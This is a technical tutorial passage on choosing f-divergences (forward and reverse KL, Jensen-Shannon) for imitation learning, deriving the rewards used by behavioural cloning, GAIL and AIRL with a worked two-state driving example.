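# Choosing an f-divergence for imitation learning: reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon, forward KL and alpha-divergences

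## What does it mean to imitate an expert by minimising a divergence?

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. It suits tasks such as driving or robotic grasping, where an expert can show the right behaviour more easily than an engineer can write a formula that scores it. One way to define imitation precisely is to treat the expert's behaviour and the learner's as two probability distributions and train the learner until they are close. The f-divergences are a large family of measures of this closeness. The best known are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first, and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which is symmetric. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) linked these divergences to three methods that train a policy against a classifier: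 reverse KL to AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), JS to GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), and forward KL to FAIRL, their own variant of AIRL.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right of an obstacle. A learner could copy the driver's proportions of left and right, or it could always pass on the same side, which is safe but loses half of the driver's repertoire. A learner with a very simple policy might even average the two directions and hit the obstacle. The choice of divergence matters only when the learner cannot reproduce the driver's mixture exactly, because the divergence then determines which errors count as worse.

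### States, policies and occupancy measures

A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed, and an action is what the driver does there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and E is the expert's policy. A demonstration is a trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, recorded from a run of the expert. The learner has access to the demonstrations but not to E.

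To compare whole behaviours, researchers count how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Ghasemipour and colleagues give the intuitive version: run the policy for infinitely many trajectories and compute the frequency of each pair. The result is the policy's occupancy measure, ρπ for the learner and ρE for the expert. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the usual formal definition,

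ρπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t counts time steps from zero and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives early steps more weight than late ones. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave that factor out, so their occupancy measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ) instead.

In a simple example, a road has two states. Every run starts at "approach", where the expert passes an obstacle on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. The car then stays in "clear road", where the only action is to drive on. With γ = 0.5, the first step carries half of the total weight and all later steps together carry the other half. The expert's occupancy measure is therefore 0.35 for (approach, left), 0.15 for (approach, right) and 0.5 for (clear road, drive on). A learner that chooses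 each side with equal probability has 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for the same pairs.

Dividing an action's weight by the total weight on its state recovers the policy: 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. Ho and Ermon use this one-to-one correspondence to search for an occupancy measure instead of a policy. Not every table of probabilities is a valid occupancy measure, because the weight on a state must equal what the starting distribution puts there plus what flows in from other states. On this road, therefore, no policy can move the weight on "approach" away from 0.5. In longer tasks, the flow depends on the learner's own choices. A learner that sometimes drives straight at the obstacle will spend the rest of those runs in a wreck, a state with zero weight in the expert's occupancy measure. Comparing occupancy measures therefore accounts for the consequences of actions as well as the actions themselves.

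### From a convex function to a divergence

The comparison works through the density ratio u = ρE/ρπ at each state-action pair. Where u is above 1, the expert goes there more often than the learner; where it is below 1, less often. An f-divergence passes this ratio through a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the generator function, and averages the result over the learner's behaviour:

D_f(ρE‖ρπ) = Σ ρπ(s, a) f(ρE(s, a)/ρπ(s, a)).

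The running example uses only the decision at the obstacle. The expert chooses left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while the learner chooses each with probability 0.5, so u is 1.4 for left and 0.6 for right. The clear-road pair would add nothing to the divergence, since u = 1 there and f(1) = 0. All logarithms are natural.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | f(1.4) | f(0.6) | Average under the learner |
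|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | 0.471 | −0.306 | 0.082 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | −0.336 | 0.511 | 0.087 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The factor u = ρE/ρπ in the forward KL generator turns an average over the learner's distribution into an average over the expert's, so 0.5 × 0.471 − 0.5 × 0.306 equals 0.7 log 1.4 + 0.3 log 0.6. Forward KL, KL(ρE‖ρπ), is therefore the average of log(ρE/ρπ) over the expert's behaviour. Reverse KL, KL(ρπ‖ρE), is the average of log(ρπ/ρE) over the learner's behaviour. JS is half of KL(ρE‖M) plus half of KL(ρπ‖M), where M is the equal mixture of the two distributions, here 0.6 and 0.4.

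The generators differ most at the extremes. If the learner does something that the expert never does, u is 0 there. The forward KL generator, u log u, is then zero, while the reverse KL generator, −log u, is infinite. If the expert does something that the learner never does, forward KL is infinite, while that behaviour contributes nothing to reverse KL. JS stays finite in both cases and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. The asymmetry between the two KLs determines whether a restricted policy averages the expert's behaviours or picks one.

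The numbers are not very comparable across rows. When the two distributions are close, JS is about a quarter of either KL direction, purely because of how its generator curves at u = 1. In the table, the same learner has a JS of 0.021 and a forward KL of 0.082.

### Behavioural cloning is a forward KL

Behavioural cloning (BC), the oldest and simplest imitation method, is defined without reference to a divergence. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, formulate BC as choosing the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs.

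Ke and colleagues show that this is forward KL minimisation over trajectories. The probability of a trajectory under π is the probability of the starting state, times π(a|s) at each step, times the probability that the environment moves to the next recorded state. Under E it is the same product with E(a|s) in place of π(a|s). In the ratio of the two, the starting state and the environment's transitions cancel, because both policies act in the same world. What remains is

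KL(expert's trajectories‖learner's trajectories) = the expert's average of Σₜ [log E(aₜ|sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

The log E term doesn't depend on the learner, so minimising the forward KL means maximising the average of log π(a|s) under the expert, which is the BC objective. In the running example, the BC loss is −0.7 log 0.5 − 0.3 log 0.5 = 0.693. Of this, 0.611 comes from the expert's randomness, which no learner can remove, and the remaining 0.082 is the forward KL from the table.

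Because of this cancellation, BC needs only recordings, with no model of the environment and no trial runs. Reverse KL averages over what the learner does, so it needs fresh samples from the learner. The same contrast holds for language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrated answers minimises forward KL, while minimising reverse KL requires answers that the model itself generates.

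With more than one decision, however, the forward KL that BC minimises is only one of the two terms that add up to KL(ρE‖ρπ). BC minimises the average, over the expert's states, of the KL between E(·|s) and π(·|s). The other term is the KL between the two policies' state frequencies. Ke and colleagues prove that an f-divergence between state-action frequencies is never larger than the same divergence between trajectories, so a perfect BC solution also matches the occupancy measure. But two imperfect learners with the same BC loss can end up in quite different states.

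Small errors compound in that gap. The demonstrations cover only states that the expert reached, so one mistake can take the learner to a state where it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revisits the classic analysis, in which the resulting loss of reward can grow with the square of the task's length.

### When every divergence has the same answer

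If the learner gives some probability to everything the expert does, the average of u under the learner is 1, because Σ ρπ × (ρE/ρπ) = Σ ρE = 1. In the running example, this average is half of 1.4 plus half of 0.6. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so D_f is at least f(1) = 0. If f is strictly convex, D_f reaches zero only when u is 1 at every pair, which means ρπ = ρE. Forward KL, reverse KL and JS therefore share the same minimum, provided that the learner can match the expert exactly. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) also observes that any divergence is at its minimum once the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly.

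So we only have a reason to prefer one divergence over another if something prevents the learner from matching the expert perfectly. The clearest obstacle is a policy class (the set of policies the learner can represent) that is too small. For example, a learner that can represent only the fair coin and a policy that goes left with probability 0.87 can't match the expert's probability of 0.7.

| Divergence | Learner at 0.5 and 0.5 | Learner at 0.87 and 0.13 | Better setting |
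|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Reverse KL | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.5 and 0.5, narrowly |

With the same expert and the same two options, the answer flips with the direction of the KL.

In practice, the policy class often doesn't contain the expert. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated manipulation tasks and found that the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did. A policy that uses only the current observation cannot reproduce such a demonstrator. Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. Lazzati and colleagues also report that diffusion policies, which can in principle represent several distinct behaviours, rarely show much of that variety in practice.

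Theoretical results support this. When the policy class contains the expert, Foster and colleagues show that BC with the logarithmic loss recovers the expert's trajectory distribution with an error that depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of the class, with no separate penalty for longer tasks. They measure the error in squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, with generator (√u − 1)². Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the assumption that the class contains the expert. They construct cases where the best available policy is within ε² of the expert, but BC returns one with error of order ε² times the number of steps, up to a ceiling. A different estimator avoids this growth in principle, but requires a min-max optimisation that they consider computationally impractical. The quadratic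 growth of the classic analysis is therefore avoidable in favourable cases, but the choice of objective matters when the class is too small to contain the expert.

Scarce data have a similar effect even with an unlimited policy class. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves most of the expert's estimated occupancy values at zero. A learner that matched those estimates exactly would avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, including good ones that the expert happened not to visit. The minimum shared by all f-divergences is then the wrong target, and a designer wants a divergence that produces sensible behaviour away from that minimum.

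Training may also stop early or get stuck. Adversarial methods estimate u with a classifier, and Arenz and Neumann note that the estimate is hardest to get right in regions that either the expert or the current policy does not visit. It also goes out of date as soon as the policy changes much. When Ke and colleagues ran reverse KL and JS versions of their algorithm on simulated robots, both stalled at saddle points, and the researchers had to add some of the true task reward to get past them. In such runs the policy does not reach the minimum that the divergences share, so what it learns depends on the slope of the chosen divergence along the way.

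### Swapped names and missing halves

Different papers on this subject give the same method contradictory labels, usually because they order the arguments of the divergence differently. If an author writes D_f(ρπ‖ρE), with the learner first, the ratio inside f is inverted and u log u becomes the generator of reverse KL. Swapping the arguments is equivalent to replacing f(u) with u f(1/u), which turns u log u into −log u and leaves JS unchanged.

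*f-GAN* (2016), the paper on generative models that supplies many of the generators used in this literature, lists u log u under KL and −log u under reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues put the expert first when they derive their general algorithm and the learner first when they summarise it. Chirra and colleagues list FAIRL under forward KL in their main text, but in an appendix they derive its reward from x log x, with the expert first, and call the divergence "reverse KL". *Latent Policies for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) assigns x ln x to AIRL, which fits the usual reading of AIRL only if the learner comes first. It also gives ½(x − 1) ln x as the JS generator, but that function yields the average of the two KL directions, which is 0.085 in the running example, about four times the JS value.

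Definitions of JS can also differ by a factor of two. Ke and colleagues list its generator without the ½, which doubles every value and raises the maximum to 2 ln 2. *Learning High-Dimensional Distributions with Latent Neural Fokker-Planck Kernels* (2021) includes the ½ in the formula for the divergence but omits it from the generator beside it. The constant doesn't affect which policy minimises JS, but it changes the strength of the imitation signal relative to any added term, such as a bonus for randomness.

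From here on, the expert comes first in D_f(ρE‖ρπ), and u = ρE/ρπ. Forward KL means KL(ρE‖ρπ), reverse KL means KL(ρπ‖ρE), and JS includes both of its KL terms, even where the original papers use different names or orders.

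## How does a choice of divergence become a reward, and what does GAIL minimise?

An imitation learner can't compute the chosen divergence D_f exactly, because the formula needs the density ratio u at every state-action pair and the learner has only samples, which are the expert's recorded pairs and the pairs its own policy produces. Adversarial imitation methods estimate u with a classifier and turn the estimate into a reward. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to collect as much of that reward as possible.

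### One round of adversarial training

A round has four steps, which the method repeats until the policy stops improving:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs that it visits.
2. Train a classifier, the discriminator D, to give the probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. Turn the discriminator's output at each of the learner's pairs into a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so that it collects more of this reward.

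In step 2 the discriminator maximises the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's. Each state-action pair contributes ρE log D + ρπ log(1 − D) to this total. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρE/D = ρπ/(1 − D), so the best D is ρE/(ρE + ρπ), or u/(1 + u). A neural network normally produces a logit, log(D/(1 − D)), and then converts it to a probability. At the optimum D/(1 − D) equals u, so the logit equals log u, which is ℓ. In the running example the optimal D is 0.583 for left and 0.375 for right, with logits of 0.336 and −0.511.

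Arenz and Neumann point out that this holds only when the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and learner pairs. With twice as many expert pairs, every logit rises by log 2, about 0.693. This is harmless if the reward is the logit itself, because every pair gains the same amount, but it distorts a reward that is nonlinear in the logit. The derivation also assumes unlimited data and a fully trained discriminator. With only a handful of demonstrations, a flexible enough discriminator could memorise them and give a D near zero to everything else. Any claim that a method minimises a divergence therefore assumes an ideal discriminator, which real training only approximates.

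Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy's expected discounted sum of rewards equals its average reward under ρπ, divided by 1 − γ. While the reward stays fixed, the reinforcement learning in step 4 therefore increases Σ ρπ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in the occupancy measure. The remaining problem is to find the r for which increasing this sum also lowers D_f.

### A divergence written as a contest

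One route to the answer starts from the tangent lines of the generator function. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents. The tangent with slope t is the line tu − f*(t), where

f*(t) = sup over u of {tu − f(u)}

is the convex conjugate of f: the distance by which the line tu has to drop until it only touches the curve. So f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t) for every slope t, with equality when t = f′(u). Now choose a slope T(s, a) for each state-action pair, put the inequality into the definition of D_f, and use ρπu = ρE. The result is

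D_f(ρE‖ρπ) ≥ Σ ρE(s, a) T(s, a) − Σ ρπ(s, a) f*(T(s, a)).

*f-GAN* takes this bound from earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues on estimating divergences. Both terms are averages, one over the expert's behaviour and one over the learner's, so samples are enough to estimate them. The bound is exact when T = f′(u) everywhere.

For example, reverse KL has f(u) = −log u, so the best T is −1/u, which is −0.714 for left and −1.667 for right. The corresponding values of f*(T) = −1 − log(−T) are −0.664 and −1.511. The expert's average of T is −1 and the learner's average of f*(T) is −1.087. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.087, the reverse KL in the running example.

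Ghasemipour and colleagues apply the bound to occupancy measures and call the resulting algorithm f-MAX. The discriminator adjusts T to raise the bound, and the policy acts to lower it. The policy affects only the subtracted term, so its reward is f*(T).

As written, f-MAX would need a new discriminator loss for each f. Most implementations instead train an ordinary classifier, which estimates u, and convert its logit, because the best T is a known function of u. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) justifies this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a classifier is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The classifier's loss can come from one divergence and the image-producing network's update from another, in which case training minimises the divergence used for the update.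 In imitation learning, the same cross-entropy classifier can therefore work for every divergence, and only the reward formula has to change.

### The reward that lowers the divergence

Differentiating D_f directly gives the same reward and explains it better. At one state-action pair the divergence is ρπ f(ρE/ρπ). If the learner visits that pair slightly more often, two things change: the pair carries more weight, and its ratio u falls. The derivative with respect to ρπ has a term for each,

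∂D_f/∂ρπ = f(u) − u f′(u).

A small change δ in the occupancy measure therefore changes the divergence by Σ δ × [f(u) − u f′(u)]. The same change alters the average of a fixed reward by Σ δ × r. For every improvement in reward to be an equal fall in divergence, the reward must be

r(u) = u f′(u) − f(u).

This is f*(T) at the optimal T. Adding a constant to r makes no difference if the total weight stays the same, because the changes δ then sum to zero. The total weight can change when an episode may end early, so constants can matter in that case. Shannon and colleagues state the same property for GANs: with the best discriminator, the gradient of the bound equals that of the divergence.

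| Divergence | u f′(u) − f(u) | Simplified reward | Left (u = 1.4) | Right (u = 0.6) | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | u = D/(1 − D) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.800 |
| Reverse KL | log u − 1 | log u = ℓ | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.847 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log((1 + u)/2) | log(1 + u) = −log(1 − D) | 0.875 | 0.470 | 0.405 |

The simplified rewards drop additive constants and, for JS, the factor ½. All three are higher for left than for right, as they should be, because the expert goes left more often than the learner. The last column gives the slope. If the learner's probability of going left rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the rule predicts that reverse KL will fall by 0.01 × 0.847, or 0.0085. It actually falls from 0.0872 to 0.0789, slightly less than predicted because of the divergence's curvature.

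Maximising a reward of −f(u) at each state-action pair is not generally equivalent to minimising D_f, even though the average of that reward under ρπ is exactly −D_f. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as fixed, so −f(u) accounts for the change in each pair's weight but omits the change in u. For reverse KL, the missing term, u f′(u), is the constant −1, so −f(u) works. For forward KL the term isn't constant, yet FAIRL still uses −f(u) as its reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose that formula because the average of u under the learner is always 1, which they took to mean that u gives the policy no signal. But the average stays at 1 only if u is recomputed as the policy changes. Within one update, u is a fixed reward of 1.4 for left and 0.6 for right.

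The rule also holds only for small changes to the policy. Under each of the three rewards in the table, the policy that always goes left collects the most reward. A learner that jumped straight to that policy would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.7), or 0.357, about four times its starting value. This is why, as Arenz and Neumann note, the convergence guarantees for adversarial imitation hold only for small policy updates. Ho and Ermon update GAIL's policy by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each step can move the policy. They did this mainly to guard against noisy gradients, but the limit also helps with this problem.

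### Which rewards belong to a divergence?

The rule also works backwards. Differentiating r(u) = u f′(u) − f(u) gives r′(u) = u f″(u), so

f″(u) = r′(u)/u.

Since u is positive, f is convex exactly where r is non-decreasing. Any reward that increases with the ratio therefore belongs to some f-divergence, whether or not its inventor had one in mind. To recover the generator, compute

f(u) = u ∫₁ᵘ r(v)/v² dv.

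For r = log u this gives u − 1 − log u, which is the reverse KL generator plus u − 1. The u − 1 term averages to zero under the learner as long as the learner gives some probability to everything the expert does. If a reward decreases over some range of u, its generator is concave there, so the argument that D_f is smallest when the learner matches the expert no longer applies.

Chirra and colleagues used an automated search for better reward formulas, and the best formula it found, sigmoid(ℓ) × ½[tanh(ℓ) + 1], passes this test. Both factors are positive and increase with ℓ, so their product also increases, and the formula has a convex generator. The paper says that the formula does not correspond to a valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees, but it has the same guarantees as the standard rewards, under the same assumptions of an ideal discriminator and small steps.

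Papers that put the learner first in the divergence use a simpler-looking rule, r = −f′(ρπ/ρE), which Chirra and colleagues apply to GAIL and AIRL. This rule gives the same rewards once the generator f is converted to match that order.

### GAIL's derivation from inverse reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon didn't start from a divergence. Their starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, and then trains a policy on that cost. Their version looks for the cost c that maximises

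−ψ(c) + min over π of {−H(π) + the learner's average of c} − the expert's average of c.

The cost should be low for the expert and high for every other policy. H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy acts randomly. The regulariser ψ(c) rules out some cost functions and penalises others. Without it, a rich enough class of cost functions would overfit a small set of demonstrations.

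Running this search and then training a policy on the result is expensive, because each trial cost requires its own round of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon's main theorem removes the intermediate step. The whole procedure is a contest in which c maximises and π minimises

−H(π) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρπ − ρE) c.

This expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so the order of the two optimisations doesn't matter. With the policy on the outside, the inner problem is to maximise Σ (ρπ − ρE) c − ψ(c) over c. That is the definition of a convex conjugate again, this time of ψ, evaluated at the difference between the two occupancy measures. The final policy is thus the one that minimises

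ψ*(ρπ − ρE) − H(π).

The regulariser ψ determines how the method measures the distance between learner and expert. If ψ is constant, ψ* is zero when the occupancy measures match and infinite otherwise, so the learner must match the expert data exactly, including the gaps in a small data set. If ψ allows only linear combinations of a few hand-picked features as costs, the result is an older family of methods called apprenticeship learning. These methods can handle large problems, but they may fail to imitate the expert when no allowed cost explains its behaviour.

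GAIL's regulariser allows any negative cost and averages a penalty over the expert's data:

g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ) for c < 0, and infinity otherwise.

The penalty grows without limit as the cost of an expert pair approaches zero, the highest value allowed. The odd-looking −c is there to cancel a term. At each state-action pair the inner problem is to maximise

(ρπ − ρE) c − ρE g(c) = ρπ c + ρE log(1 − eᶜ).

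Substituting c = log(1 − D) turns the right-hand side into ρπ log(1 − D) + ρE log D, which is the discriminator's objective from step 2. Searching for a cost function therefore amounts to training a classifier, and the reward is the negative of the cost, −log(1 − D).

Substituting the optimal D into the objective gives 2·JS − 2 ln 2. In the running example the discriminator reaches −1.344, while a coin flip would score −1.386, and half of the gap is the JS of 0.021. GAIL's policy therefore minimises

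2·JS(ρE, ρπ) − λH(π),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon define JS without the halves, so the 2 does not appear in their formula.

With λ above zero, the best policy does not copy the expert exactly. In the running example, λ = 0.1 would make the learner go left with probability 0.67 instead of 0.7, even if it could represent 0.7 perfectly. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on eight of their nine tasks, so GAIL's objective on those tasks was JS alone. The exception was Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, λ = 0.001 improved the average score there from −67 to −32, compared with −11 for behavioural cloning and −4 for the expert.

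Ghasemipour and colleagues show that f-MAX fits into the same framework. Averaging f*(c) − c over the expert's data gives a regulariser whose conjugate is D_f(ρπ‖ρE), with the learner's distribution as the first argument. GAIL's penalty has this form, with f*(c) = −log(1 − eᶜ), which *f-GAN* lists as the conjugate for the original GAN objective.

### Two formulas for GAIL's reward

The literature gives two versions of GAIL's reward, although this derivation settles it. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that GAIL trains its policy to maximise log D, where D is the probability that a pair came from the expert, and that this minimises JS. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, attribute −log(1 − D) to the GAIL paper and describe log D as a natural choice that they had not seen in the literature. Chirra and colleagues also use −log(1 − D)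 as GAIL's reward. They list log D separately as "GAIL-heuristic" and assign it to an unnamed f-divergence.

Notation may explain the confusion. Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a pair came from the learner, so the cost in their algorithm is log D. Someone who takes D as the probability that the pair came from the expert, and the cost as a reward, will also write log D. The two misreadings together are hard to notice, because this reward still rises with u and so moves the policy towards the expert.

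It does not minimise JS, though. Since D = u/(1 + u), the reward log D equals log u − log(1 + u), and its derivative is 1/(u(1 + u)). The convexity test gives

f″(u) = 1/(u²(1 + u)),

which is positive, so log D belongs to a genuine divergence. Integrating twice gives the generator (1 + u) log((1 + u)/(2u)), up to a multiple of u − 1. The learner's average of this generator is

2·KL(M‖ρE),

where M is the equal mixture of expert and learner. In effect the policy minimises a reverse KL in which the learner's distribution has first been blended half and half with the expert's.

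| Reward | u = 0.01 | u = 0.6 | u = 1.4 | u = 100 | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.010 | 0.470 | 0.875 | 4.615 | 2·JS |
| log D | −4.615 | −0.981 | −0.539 | −0.010 | 2·KL(M‖ρE) |
| Sum of the two, log u | −4.605 | −0.511 | 0.336 | 4.605 | Reverse KL |

The two formulas distinguish pairs best at opposite ends of the range of u. Where the learner does things that the expert almost never does, −log(1 − D) is nearly flat, giving 0.010 to a pair with u = 0.01 and 0.001 to one with u = 0.001. The reward log D separates the same pairs clearly, at −4.6 and −6.9. Where the expert goes far more often than the learner, log D is nearly flat and −log(1 − D) keeps rising. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the GAIL reward as one that only discourages the policy from exceeding the expert's frequency. That description fits log D, but the reward that Ho and Ermon derived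 does nearly the opposite.

The two rewards add up to log u, the reverse KL reward (and the one usually given for AIRL, which has a specially built discriminator). The rule is linear, so the divergences add up as well:

KL(ρπ‖ρE) = 2·JS + 2·KL(M‖ρE).

In the running example this is 0.042 + 0.045 = 0.087. Each version of GAIL thus minimises one part of the reverse KL.

The difference can change which policy is optimal. For the learner restricted to a fair coin or a policy that goes left with probability 0.87, JS was slightly lower for the fair coin. Like reverse KL, the divergence behind log D is lower for the 0.87 policy (0.037, against 0.045 for the fair coin).

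GAN researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. In the original GAN analysis, the image generator minimises log(1 − D), which corresponds to GAIL's −log(1 − D) reward. This signal is very weak early in training, when the classifier can easily distinguish generated images from real ones. The usual remedy, non-saturating training, is to maximise log D instead. *f-GAN* extends this remedy to other divergences and argues that it preserves the stationary point. That is reassuring when the generator can match the data exactly, but it gives little indication of which imperfect solution the generator will reach when it can't.

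Shannon and colleagues show that non-saturating training approximately minimises a different divergence, 4·KL(M‖ρE) in the notation used here, which they call the softened reverse KL. Their 4 differs from the 2 above only because they scale every divergence so that f″(1) = 1. To check the result, they trained a GAN simple enough to watch its parameters directly. The original update converged to a minimum of JS, and the non-saturating update to a minimum of the softened reverse KL. They classify the softened reverse KL as mode-seeking and similar to reverse KL, which they think helps explain why GANs trained this way produce sharp images with little variety. The same change has a larger effect on forward KL. It rewards the network with T instead of f*(T), and for forward KL T is 1 + log u, so the training minimises reverse KL.

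An experiment with "GAIL" is therefore evidence about JS only if its code used −log(1 − D). If the code used log D, the experiment is evidence about a divergence closely related to reverse KL. Also, −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative, which can affect results in tasks where episodes can end early.

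## Does AIRL minimise the reverse KL divergence?

GAIL's two reward formulas add up to log D − log(1 − D), which is the reward that AIRL gives its policy. With an ideal discriminator, it equals ℓ, the reverse KL reward. But Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to recover the expert's reward function so that a robot could relearn a task after its body or surroundings had changed. A copied policy is of little use then. For example, a car that has only learned to pass on the left will fail when something blocks the left side, while a reward for reaching the far end of the road still applies.

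### A discriminator with the policy built in

GAIL's discriminator can't supply such a reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 everywhere, so every state-action pair gets the same reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. The ideal discriminator depends on the expert's density and the learner's. The learner's policy is known, so we can insert it into the discriminator and train the network to learn only the expert's part.

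Finn and colleagues worked with whole trajectories, which Fu and colleagues found too noisy in practice. AIRL applies the same idea to single state-action pairs:

D(s, a) = exp R(s, a)/(exp R(s, a) + π(a|s)).

R is the learned reward network, and the logit is R(s, a) − log π(a|s). Since the ideal logit is ℓ, the ideal R is ℓ + log π(a|s). Arenz and Neumann rewrite this as

R(s, a) = log E(a|s) + log(ρE(s)/ρπ(s)),

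where ρE(s) and ρπ(s) are the total weights on state s. In the running example both policies put the same weight on "approach", so the second term is zero and R is log 0.7 = −0.357 for left and log 0.3 = −1.204 for right. As the learner moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the logits shrink from 0.336 and −0.511 to zero, but R stays where it is.

### The derivation from maximum likelihood

Fu and colleagues derive AIRL from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the expert as good but not perfect. It models the probability of a trajectory as proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of the starting state and the environment's transitions. The method looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Like behavioural cloning, this minimises a forward KL, in this case from the expert's distribution over trajectories to the model's.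 *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) accordingly lists AIRL under forward KL over trajectories, but with an asterisk.

Increasing the likelihood means raising the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowering it along those that the model predicts. Sampling from the model is hard, so AIRL samples from the learner's policy and trains that policy to behave as the model predicts. The policy step minimises KL(learner's trajectories‖model's trajectories), which is the same as maximising the learner's total of R − log π. This is a reverse KL because the learner comes first. The original derivation therefore contains both directions of the KL. Finn and colleagues consider the combination useful because a flexible reward network can represent several distinct behaviours, and a simpler policy trained on it will concentrate on some of them instead of averaging them.

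The asterisk concerns importance weights, which correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. Ni and colleagues, and Arenz and Neumann, show that AIRL's weights are correct only once the learner has matched the expert. Every f-divergence is zero at that point, so the derivation shows that AIRL and maximum likelihood share a solution, but not that AIRL reduces the forward KL before reaching it.

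The error isn't always serious. When R equals log π, the discriminator's gradient is exactly half of the likelihood gradient, so both point in the same direction. For example, suppose R starts at log 0.5 for both sides, so that the fair coin is the best policy for it. Raising R for left then increases the log-likelihood at a rate of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the discriminator's objective at a rate of ½ × 0.7 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.1. Once training moves R away from log π, the two gradients can also point in different directions.

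### The derivation from the ideal discriminator

Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse only the policy's objective, ignoring the reward network. AIRL's reward is the discriminator's logit, which equals ℓ = log ρE − log ρπ when the discriminator is optimal. The learner's average reward is then Σ ρπ (log ρE − log ρπ), which is −KL(ρπ‖ρE).

In the running example, the average is 0.5 × 0.336 − 0.5 × 0.511 = −0.087, the reverse KL with its sign changed.

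This argument also holds for AIRL's own discriminator if R is unrestricted, because subtracting log π from R can then produce any logit, so the ideal logit is still ℓ. Ni and colleagues object that the argument assumes an ordinary discriminator. They correctly point out that with AIRL's discriminator the ideal R contains the density ratio and so depends on the current policy, which a fixed expert reward should not. They conclude from this that AIRL doesn't minimise the reverse KL over state-action pairs, which doesn't follow. Their objection does rule out treating R as the expert's true reward before the learner has matched the expert's state frequencies.

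### Can AIRL take large policy steps?

Arenz and Neumann noticed another difference. An ordinary adversarial method freezes its whole reward during the policy step, including the −log π inside AIRL's logit. AIRL lets that term change with the policy, which turns it into an entropy bonus. If π̃ is the old policy, on which the discriminator was trained, and π the new one, AIRL maximises

Σ ρπ [log(ρE/ρπ̃) − log(π/π̃)].

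The first term is the old log-ratio, used as a fixed reward. The second penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one. The penalty's slope is zero at π = π̃, so it has no effect on very small steps, but it matters a great deal for large ones. On the running example's road, a frozen ℓ would push the learner to "always left", with a reverse KL of 0.357. AIRL's objective is highest when the learner goes left with probability 0.7, so one full update reproduces the expert.

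Arenz and Neumann argue that this works in general, because AIRL minimises an upper bound on the reverse KL. The new policy's reverse KL is exactly

KL(ρπ‖ρE) = Σ ρπ log(ρπ̃/ρE) + KL(ρπ‖ρπ̃).

The last term depends on state frequencies that the learner can't measure until it runs the new policy. Replacing it with a term that is at least as large, and zero at the old policy π̃, gives an upper bound that equals the divergence there. Any policy that lowers the bound must also lower the divergence, however far it is from the old policy. The proof that the expectation-maximisation algorithm works has the same structure.

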